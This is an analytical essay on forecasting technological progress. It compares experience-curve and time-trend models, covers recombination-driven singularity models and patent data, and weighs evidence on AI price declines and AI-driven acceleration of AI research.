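Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every year and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Both laws predict that cost will fall 20% a year. Growth then slows, so that cumulative production takes two years to double. Wright's law now predicts a fall of about 11% a year, since the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89, while Moore's law still predicts 20%. Five years after the slowdown, a product that had cost $100 would cost $57 under Wright's law and $33 under Moore's.

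Even that gap takes years to detect, because random shocks accumulate while it widens by 0.11 log units a year. With a volatility of 0.15, about the value for solar modules, the gap would take roughly seven years to exceed two standard deviations of the accumulated shocks, and almost thirty with a volatility of 0.3.

A real slowdown is also more gradual than this example. If output has doubled every year and then stays flat, cumulative production still grows by 50% in the first flat year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. Wright's law then predicts cost falls of 12%, 9% and 7%. A complete halt in production would be the clearest test, because Wright's law predicts no further fall in costs after it, but producers who halt seldom keep publishing their costs.

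### Does production cut cost, or does low cost raise production?

People often use Wright's law to justify subsidies, arguing that buying more of a product now will make it cheaper later. This argument holds only if production causes costs to fall. Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In log units, its two equations are

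yearly fall in cost = a + b × growth in cumulative production

growth in production = d + ε × yearly fall in cost

Here a is progress that would happen anyway, b is the true effect of experience, d is growth in demand for reasons other than price, and ε is the response of demand to price. If production grows steadily, cumulative production grows at the same rate, and someone who compares cost with experience alone will estimate the effect of experience as

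(a + bd) / (aε + d)

Suppose that experience has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Suppose also that outside advances cut cost by 0.10 a year, ε is 2 and d is 0.11. Production then grows by 0.31 a year, and the estimate of b is 0.10/0.31, or 0.32. This corresponds to the familiar 20% fall in cost per doubling, but a government that bought more of the product would not lower its future cost, because experience has no effect.

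Adding a time trend to the regression lets it estimate a and b separately, but the estimates are unreliable when experience grows steadily, because experience is then almost a time trend itself. In Nordhaus's own data, some estimates of the experience effect changed more than tenfold once the regression included a trend.

Products that improve before they reach the market avoid part of this problem, because commercial production cannot explain their improvement. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, showed that such products can improve substantially. Progress therefore does not require production experience, though that experience may still matter once commercial production begins.

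Production can also speed up progress by encouraging research. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a study of the chemical industry in which the products with the closest link between experience and cost were also those with their own research projects. A company has more reason to improve a process it expects to use heavily. A fall in production would then slow progress even if workers learned nothing from making the product, because the company would fund less research.

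### Wartime factories as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need production that changes for reasons unrelated to cost and doesn't grow smoothly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders later leveled off and fell. Battlefield needs drove demand. A review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price had been among the criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three in force from March 1942.

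Production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 cars a month in September 1943, dropped sharply by the following spring and never regained its peak, but labor hours per car kept falling. This suggests that cumulative production mattered more than current output, but for a single product, progress that depended only on time would look much the same. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore pooled many products whose production had risen and fallen at different times. They regressed monthly changes in cost on changes in experience, with a constant term for progress that would have happened regardless of experience. For 523 products, they had only an early and a late cost, so they compared the two.

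| Data | Cost fall per doubling of experience | Share of the average cost fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time thus contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. If the same split held for the product in the earlier example, its cost would fall by about 15% a year after the slowdown and reach $43 after five years, instead of $57 or $33.

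The labor data give the firmest estimate of the effect of experience. That estimate barely changed when each series was given its own time trend. The effect in contract prices disappeared under the same check, though the new estimate was too uncertain to rule out the original figure. But labor hours can also fall because a factory buys better machines, and an earlier study of Liberty cargo ships found that machinery explained much of what others had credited to learning. "Experience" in these regressions includes anything that grows with a product's cumulative output.

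Wartime production also differs from AI development because factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Boeing, for example, settled the main design of its B-17 bomber after 134 of the 6,981 planes. So the wartime results are probably a better guide to the cost of running an existing model than to the abilities of the next one.

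### What counts as experience in AI

A forecaster applying Wright's law to AI has to choose a measure of experience. Tokens served are the closest match to units produced. Serving more tokens gives engineers more chances to find savings and brings in revenue that pays for research, but it affects the next model's abilities less directly.

Training computation is closer to what produces those abilities, but a company can repeat an old training method on more chips and learn little. Research effort, measured in staff time or experiments, fits Funk and Magee's cases better, but companies seldom publish it, and AI systems now do part of the work. Cumulative models would be easy to count on Hugging Face, but the count would give a minor fine-tune as much weight as DeepSeek-V3.

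The choice of experience measure changes the estimated learning rate even when the price data stay the same. Suppose the price of some task falls fivefold a year. Each doubling of experience cuts the price by 38% if the chosen measure grows tenfold a year, and by 64% if it grows threefold. Sahal's point applies to both measures, so a good fit doesn't favor either. The two measures give different forecasts only when growth in one slows and growth in the other doesn't.

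The forecaster must also decide whose experience counts. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examined this choice for electrolyzers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. China and Western countries each make the two main types, so experience could be shared across all four groups or separate for each. Suppose the four groups start with equal cumulative production, then one increases its total tenfold while the others stop producing. If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, separate learning cuts the growing group's cost by 52% and leaves the others unchanged, while shared learning cuts the cost for all four by 32%. Atouife and Jenkins found that plausible choices led to widely different cost forecasts, and they recommend running forecasts under several of them.

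A record of which AI models descend from which can help show what experience developers share. Moonshot benefited from DeepSeek's experience with model design when it copied the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, but not necessarily from DeepSeek's experience of serving customers. Design experience should therefore count as shared wherever developers publish their architectures, while know-how about running data centers may stay inside each company. If so, after a developer publishes a cheaper design, costs should fall faster at companies that adopt it than at similar companies that do not, even if both groups serve the same number of tokens.

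### Price, cost and capability

AI companies usually charge by the million tokens, and their price lists are the closest equivalent to the long cost records of older technologies. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) reports that the price of a million input tokens fell 600-fold, from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The price fell nearly fourfold a year, even though the newer model is much better.

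Du also divides models into three price tiers and fits an exponential decline to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.59 years in the flagship tier, but the fits explain only 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation. Du concludes that flagship prices don't follow an exponential decline, but the way the tiers are defined makes such a decline hard to detect. They are defined mainly by price, with flagships above $5 per million tokens, so a model whose price falls far enough leaves the flagship tier, and that tier's data omit the price cut. Du's example of the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30, which is a flagship price under that definition.

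Token prices also mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. If the price per token halves but a new model uses ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, the answer costs five times as much. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Price of Progress* by calculating the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the price of reaching a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

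The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. With all models included, the decline was almost half as fast. The rate also varied with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year across tasks and levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates to counting tokens, leaving out the market's earliest years, and including almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

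Prices can fall further than costs, because sellers can accept a smaller profit. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that OpenAI's price reflected market power. Some of it probably did, but the inference depends on DeepSeek having covered its costs and on the two models costing about the same to run.

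Gundlach and colleagues estimated costs from the prices of models with openly available weights. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they estimate that better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year. Du attributes essentially all of the decline to software and design and none to hardware. The software share is a residual, however, so it may also include shrinking profit margins.

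While existing capabilities got cheaper, the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending therefore accompanied much of the measured progress, and a forecast of capability at any price shouldn't be used as a forecast of what a user with a fixed budget will get.

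None of these price studies tests whether experience drives the decline. Their trend regressions fit price against date, so they assume a version of Moore's law. A test would need data on tokens served, including a period when their growth slowed. Suppose the price of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score had been falling fivefold a year while cumulative tokens grew tenfold a year, and token growth then slowed to 3.2-fold a year, or half as many doublings. Over the next two years, Moore's law would predict a 25-fold fall in price and Wright's law a fivefold one. A fall of less than about 11-fold would favor Wright's law. Using open models would make it less likely that a price war is mistaken for technical progress.

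### A six-week delay in training

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, a small example of a deliberate slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explaining that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend.

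The effect of the delay depends on what drives progress. If progress depends only on calendar time, the delay has no effect. If each advance has to wait for the company's next large training run, every later advance slips by six weeks. If progress depends mainly on research, the slip should be shorter, because researchers can continue smaller experiments while the large run waits.

If research effort drives progress, another of Anthropic's decisions could matter more. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If a company with 1,000 researchers moved 100 of them, and its progress were proportional to the number who remained, a year's progress would take about 40 days longer. The actual effect could be much smaller if the remaining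 researchers drop their least useful projects first, or if computing power limits progress more than staff do.

A delay that recurs with every new AI model can postpone progress by more than its own length. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait, which limits the loss. These results depend on how much AI speeds up AI research.

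Anthropic's delay is too short to show whether time or accumulated effort drives progress. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, even a full six-week delay would make the horizon on a given date only about 23% shorter. The 80% interval for November 2027 extends a factor of three in each direction, and another company's model may hold the record by then. Anthropic's internal data would be more informative if they showed how fast its research advanced while the training run was on hold.

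## Testing whether progress should accelerate

Recombination gives a reason for progress to speed up on its own, which neither Moore's law nor Wright's law does. If inventors make new things out of existing ones, each invention adds a possible ingredient for later ones, and more ingredients allow more combinations.

Suppose that each pair of existing inventions has the same small chance of producing a new one in any year. A hundred inventions form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of new inventions per year. For a large stock N, this gives

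dN/dt = μN²

where dN/dt is the number of new inventions per year and μ reflects how often a pair succeeds. The percentage growth rate is μN, which rises as the stock grows. Starting from a stock of N₀, the solution is

N(t) = 1 / (μ(tₛ − t)), where tₛ = 1/(μN₀)

This is hyperbolic growth. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, tₛ, called a singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next three take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and all later doublings fit into the 2.5 years after that.

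No real stock of inventions becomes infinite, so the equation has to fail before tₛ. Forecasters need to know whether it holds long enough to affect their forecasts.

### When old inventions go out of use

The simple equation assumes that a steam valve from 1850 is as likely to contribute to a new invention as last year's microchip. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, replaced that assumption with two adjustable numbers. The average number of earlier inventions that go into a new one is k, and γ measures how quickly inventions go out of use. An invention's weight is x^(−γ), where x is the number of inventions made since, so γ = 0 means no aging at all. For γ below 1, adding up the weights gives a usable stock proportional to N^(1−γ). Combining k members of that stock gives

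dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

Growth diverges at a finite date if the exponent k(1−γ) exceeds 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and is slower than exponential if it is below 1. With γ = 0.6, growth diverges if inventions combine three predecessors (an exponent of 1.2) but not if they combine two (0.8).

Under this rule, weights fall slowly and old inventions always keep some influence. Solé and colleagues also tried exponential aging, in which the weight is e^(−γx). The usable stock then levels off at 1/γ, however many inventions accumulate. A constant stock produces a constant number of new inventions per year, so N eventually grows linearly. In their example, γ is two per million, so the usable stock never exceeds 500,000 inventions. Growth looks hyperbolic at first and then settles at 200,000 inventions a year.

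That result depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions. If inventions instead went out of use after an average of L years, the usable stock P would follow dP/dt = μP² − P/L. It would shrink to zero if it started below 1/(μL) and diverge if it started above. AI developers usually abandon a model because better ones have appeared, so counting later inventions, as Solé and colleagues do, fits AI better than counting years.

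Researchers can also use the formula to test whether growth should accelerate without fitting a curve, by estimating k and γ from records of descent. A fine-tuned model has one parent, so k is 1 and the exponent can't exceed 1. Fine-tuning alone should therefore make the number of models grow exponentially at most. Merging models and borrowing design features raise k. But N counts inventions without measuring their quality, so faster growth in the number of models would not by itself mean that the best ones were improving faster.

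### The patent fit that pointed to 2027

Solé and colleagues compared the model with United States patents from 1835 to 2010 and found three phases. The exponent on N was about 1 during the industrial revolution, about 0.5 through the world wars and the Depression, and about 2 in the latest phase. An exponent of 2 is the value expected from pairwise combination. For the latest phase, they fitted N as proportional to (tₛ − t)^(−0.87), close to the power of −1 expected from pure pairwise combination. They tried different values of tₛ, the date of the singularity, and 2027 fit best.

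Patent counts since then allow a real test. IPWatchdog's *Eleven Million Patents* (2021) dates the 11 millionth US patent to 11 May 2021. FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists yearly grants in *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021). Subtracting the grants made after 2010 from 11 million gives a total of about 7.9 million at the end of 2010. In the table, the fitted curve starts from that total, with the singularity set at 1 January 2027.

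| End of year | Fitted curve, millions of patents | Actual grants, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 2015 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| 2025 | 88 | 12.5 |

The curve requires about 40 million new patents in 2025 alone. The patent office issued about 325,800 that year, almost the same as in 2024 (Crouch, 2025, *The Surprising Headline of 2025*). Moving the singularity to the last day of 2027 lowers the curve's cumulative total for 2025 to 51 million, which is still four times too high. Solé and colleagues describe their data as patents filed, so grants may not match their series exactly, but applications fell 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019 (Davis, 2026, *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth*).

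For most of the 2010s, though, the record seemed to support accelerating growth. Between 2010 and 2019, the cumulative total grew by about a third and yearly grants grew by 61%, implying an exponent of about 1.7. Anyone who updated the analysis in 2019 could have concluded that the hyperbola was roughly right except for its date. But between 2019 and 2025, yearly grants fell by 8% even as the total grew by another 19%.

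A footnote in the 2014 paper says that deciding which years to fit is "far from simple", because economic conditions and the patent office's own policies affect the counts. The text says the fit uses data after 1980, but a caption says after 1950. The text also dates the latest phase from 1990 but starts the fit earlier because a change in office policy had caused a drop in patents. The published version, *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), omits the fit and says that the model is not meant to reproduce the patent series. The failed forecast therefore counts against the fitted curve more than against the idea of recombination.

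Patent grants have stayed near 325,000 a year since 2021, which is weak evidence for exponential aging. Aging would lead to this kind of straight-line growth in the cumulative total, but applications were still rising until 2024, so a shortage of examiners could also have caused the plateau.

### The Adjacent Possible equation

Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible leads to a more explosive model, because it counts combinations of every size as well as pairs. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, where TAP stands for the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, write it as

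Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Mₜ + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i)

Here Mₜ is the number of items at step t, and δ is the share of items that disappear at each step. C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from Mₜ, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The sum runs from i = 2 to Mₜ. If every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

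Lower success rates delay the explosion but don't prevent it. If one combination in a hundred succeeds, a starting set of two items takes 85 steps to grow past ten billion. If one in ten thousand succeeds, it takes 7,800 steps. The number of items barely grows for most of that time. It never becomes infinite, because each step adds a finite number of items, but in any continuous-time version of the equation it reaches infinity at a finite date.

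Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a random, continuous-time version. Starting with ten items, and with each combination of i items producing a new one at rate 0.01ⁱ, the process explodes after 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. If items can also disappear, the process is certain either to explode or to die out.

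In one variant of the model in *The TAP equation*, Cortês and colleagues also let single items be modified, at 1% per step, and cut the success rate of combinations to one in a million. The number of items then grows exponentially for about 210 steps and suddenly explodes, with essentially no warning during the exponential phase. A long exponential record therefore doesn't rule out a later explosion, but the theory is also compatible with almost any record so far. It makes a testable prediction only if someone estimates the success rates independently, before the explosion.

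Even if patents arise from combinations, the patent record can be explained without a singularity. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) interprets the growth in patents since 1900 as exponential. It applies the adjacent-possible equation to the technology codes that examiners assign, measuring time by the number of codes instead of by years. In this model, patents grow exponentially with the number of codes. Because the number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980, patents grew exponentially over time too. The model has no singularity, but it doesn't explain the rate at which new codes appear.

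### The cost of searching

A shortage of technologies to combine does not seem to limit invention. In the patent records that Youn and colleagues studied, inventors kept producing new combinations at a steady rate even after new technology codes became rare. The roughly 161,000 codes could form about 13 billion pairs, but inventors had taken out only about eight million patents by 2010. Patents have also become more complex. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents have a single code, compared with about 12% of recent ones.

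If the number of possible combinations determined the pace of invention, the number of patents would have grown far faster than it did. Inventors evidently try only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and they often stay close to what they know. Among patents with more than one technology code, the share that combine codes from a single class fell to about 30% after the Second World War, then began rising around 1970 and reached about half. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, find patent data compatible with a growing core of fields that benefit from one another's inventions. Such feedback is necessary for acceleration, but it isn't enough if inventors can't test the extra combinations it creates.

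In the simplest model of limited search, inventors can test S combinations a year and a fixed share f of them succeed. The number of new inventions per year is fS, however many inventions already exist. Progress accelerates only if S grows, such as when there are more inventors or each one can test more combinations. Cortês and colleagues mention a version of their equation in which the number of inventors limits testing, but leave it for future work.

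Testing also gets harder when the parts of a design depend on one another. *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, 2011) models this by dividing a technology into components, which *Using structural diversity to measure the complexity of technologies* describes as parts of a product or steps in a process. Two components are linked if changing one affects the other. Each time, an inventor changes a component along with those linked to it, and keeps the changes only if the total cost of those components falls.

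In a simple case, every attempt changes d components, where d is the design complexity, and gives each one a random new cost between 0 and 1. Once the total cost s is below 1, the chance that an attempt will lower it is sᵈ/d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. Halving s makes success 2ᵈ times rarer, so to halve the cost again, inventors need about twice as many attempts in total if d is 1, and about eight times as many if d is 3. Cost therefore falls roughly as the number of attempts to the power −1/d, which is Wright's law with attempts in place of production. Progress slows down unless attempts keep multiplying.

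Recombination should therefore accelerate progress, because more inventions mean more combinations to try, while design complexity should slow it, because improvements to a complex design get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast the capacity for testing grows, and in AI research that capacity may depend on AI itself.

### Why a short series can't settle the question

Suppose a measure of progress doubles in five years. An exponential curve and a hyperbola can both pass through the starting and five-year points, and they barely differ in between.

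| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7.5 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 3.48 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 4.00 | infinite |

At the midpoint of the five years, the two curves differ by only 6%. With a volatility of 0.15 a year, about the value for solar modules, random shocks would typically move the value at that point by about 17%, so no statistical method can reliably choose between the curves using only those five years of data. With more years of data, the gap first exceeds two standard deviations of the accumulated shocks just after year eight, less than two years before the hyperbola goes to infinity.

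Fitted singularity dates also move as new data arrive. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about eight billion. Bellina and colleagues repeat the 1960 paper's observation that a forecast made in Charlemagne's time, with data up to the year 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, while one made in Napoleon's time would have put it 30 years ahead. Bellina and colleagues' own fit, with data up to 2020, gives 2084.

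A better check is to compare successive doubling times. In exponential growth these stay equal, and in pairwise combination each is half the previous one. Three or four doublings are much more informative than one, provided the measure hasn't changed.

Combined growth can also speed up temporarily when a faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the combined growth rate approaches tenfold even if neither company speeds up, and then it stops rising. Progress in a capability series can speed up temporarily in the same way when a faster-improving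 company starts setting the records.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI systems can now do some of the searching and testing in AI research, so better systems could speed up the work that produces their successors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to look for this effect in its internal data. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

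The main measure in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

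Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help competitors.

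In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that for AI progress to double in speed, researchers must become much more than twice as productive. A model's capability depends on training computation and on the efficiency of the methods. If both contributed equally before and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. Progress in methods depends on researchers' labor and on computation for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor, so researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

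The result depends heavily on the weight given to labor. If methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, the required productivity gain is about sixfold when labor has a weight of 0.5, but 21-fold when its weight is 0.3. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which is close to the estimate of ten but adds little support for it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

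Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026 (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had followed a steady trend. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to extra computation and organizational investment. But the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in late November.

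These statements can all be true. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have different indexes. METR's estimate is of the rate of progress at one company, while the share of code that needs human help describes how the other company works. Kavukcuoglu's remark is about causes. If new ideas get harder to find every year, AI could make a major and growing contribution to research that only keeps the rate of progress constant.

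A doubled rate also does not mean that progress will keep accelerating. AI may have given research a single boost, after which the index rises in a straight line again, but more steeply. Alternatively, better models may keep raising the rate. Cotra considers this the reasonable default and argues that simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is a weak basis for extrapolation, because inventors of complex products often discover the hardest component only after they have improved the others.

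### Data that would separate steady from accelerating progress

One year of METR's time horizons would not be enough to tell whether progress is accelerating. If the growth rate behind the 400-hour forecast for November 2027 rose smoothly and doubled by then, the horizon would reach about 1,100 hours, still inside the forecast's 80% interval. After a second year, steady growth would give about 4,000 hours and continued acceleration about 900,000. That difference would be obvious in principle, but nobody can time people on tasks that take 900,000 hours, which is more than four centuries of full-time work.

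Anthropic's index allows an earlier test if METR or Anthropic repeats the analysis for October 2026 to October 2027. The baseline should still be the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and the method should stay the same, because different methods gave such different answers. The new rate should be about 1.9 times the baseline if there was a single lasting boost, 3.8 times if the rate doubled again, and equal to the baseline if the old pace returned. The geometric midpoints between these values are about 1.4 and 2.7. A result above 2.7 would favor continuing acceleration, a result between 1.4 and 2.7 would favor a lasting boost, and a result below 1.4 would suggest that the speed-up was temporary.

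The test needs to account for changes in how fast training computation grows, since these could alter the rate of progress without any feedback from AI. Anthropic's six-week training delay could also lower the measured rate, so a low figure would be harder to interpret than a high one.

The amount of training computation needed to reach a fixed score would be an even better measure, because computation has a constant unit. If that amount had been falling threefold a year and research on methods became 2.5 times as fast, it would fall about 16-fold a year. This difference should be visible even in noisy data. Companies could also test the cause directly by randomly assigning research teams either the newest model or a year-old one, then comparing how much each group improves training efficiency.

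Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that resembles these tests but is easier to meet. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings already meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. But a company can meet the policy's threshold by expecting a speed-up that never comes. Only the observed rate matters for forecasting, and Google DeepMind could check it independently by publishing its index for the same twelve months.

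## Estimating the chance of a sudden jump

A forecast based on a smooth curve, steady or accelerating, also fails if progress arrives in one large step. To estimate how often that happens, a forecaster has to decide which kinds of change to count. A burst of design change is a short period in which makers alter many features of a technology, after a long period in which they altered few. A jump in performance, or discontinuity, is many years of progress in one step. A lasting change of slope makes progress faster in later years, whether or not it starts with a jump.

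A field often changes its methods or starts progressing faster without a large jump in performance. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labeling contest in 2012, led much of the field to switch to similar designs, but its score was only a few years ahead of the trend. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 a year afterwards, but the biggest single jump was equal to only 25 years of progress at the earlier rate.

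### Bursts of design change

The Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia pass their languages and looms down within families, so researchers can compare how the two change. In *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025) recorded 216 features of 29 looms and the words that 102 languages use for 90 basic concepts. They built Bayesian trees for the looms and for the languages, and concluded that the looms had changed in bursts and the languages fairly smoothly.

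The looms of Hainan island have barely changed in four thousand years, and they closely match a loom from a Chinese grave of about 2500 BC. But weavers in northern Vietnam and Laos developed a series of new frames, mostly within the last thousand years. Weavers in three other places began using a fixed beam to hold the finished cloth, with no sign of gradual development, which suggests that they copied it from neighbors.

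Buckley and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parts depend on one another. A random change is usually harmless in a word but likely to stop a loom working. But a new frame makes other changes possible. Once a loom has overhead beams, for example, the weaver can hang a heavier comb and use it to beat the threads into place. The researchers sorted loom features into four levels, from basic ones to those that depend on several others. Basic features changed most slowly and third-level features fastest. The fourth level had only 13 features, too few to give a clear rate.

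The contrast with languages is weaker than it sounds. The word list covers concepts such as "water" and "nose", which linguists choose because nearly every language has them, while the loom data include almost every working part. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that newer vocabulary would have behaved differently. The languages didn't change at a constant rate either. A model that assumed a constant rate dated their common ancestor to about 9,000 years ago, while one that let the rate vary dated it to 5,300 years ago. The researchers think part of this gap arose because some related words weren't recognized as related.

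Missing intermediate forms can also make gradual change look like a burst. If makers change one feature a year for ten years and only the first and last versions survive, the ten changes will seem to have happened at once. The theory of punctuated equilibrium, which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed for fossils, holds that species stay stable for long periods and change rapidly when they split. *Ancient technology and punctuated change* credits it with explaining why long sequences of intermediate fossils are missing. But poor preservation would leave the same gaps. The loom study includes just one archaeological loom, and its evidence for sudden arrivals of the fixed beam is partly the absence of intermediates. One loom from Libo, in southern China, shows what an intermediate might look like. It still uses the weaver's body for tension but has several parts typical of fixed-beam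 looms.

In a more formal test, *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* compares the amount of change between the root of the tree and each tip with the number of branching points on the way. Suppose every line accumulates 20 changes through steady drift. If splitting has no effect, lines with two and six splits both show 20 changes. If each split adds three changes, they show 26 and 38. *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* traces this kind of test to Pagel, Venditti and Meade, and earlier work using it found that even languages sometimes change in bursts. Uneven records can bias this test too, because a line with more surviving relatives has more points at which researchers can detect a change.

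Programming languages are much better documented than looms. *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (Crafa, 2015) describes a study by Sergi Valverde and Ricard Solé of 347 languages that appeared between 1952 and 2010. They used Wikipedia to list the languages that had influenced each one, treated the most influential as its parent, and recorded the other links separately as borrowing. The resulting tree branches rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s, with the rise of structured programming, and again in the 1980s, with the personal computer.

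That is evidence of bursts in the number of new languages, not in how much each language changed. Assigning each language a single parent also hides mixing. Crafa argues that a network would describe these languages better, since designers deliberately combine features from several. Releases can make change look abrupt too, because a language changes officially only when its designers publish a new specification, however long they experimented beforehand.

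AI models have the same problem, since outsiders saw none of the designs that Moonshot rejected for Kimi K2. A gradual search inside a company can therefore look like a sudden change in public. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras separated by sudden transitions, with AlexNet marking one boundary. The boundaries were chosen after the fact, so the scheme describes the history but doesn't test whether the changes were sudden. The paper proposes testing this by looking for a sharp rise in the variety of AI systems in use, but leaves calibrating the test to later work.

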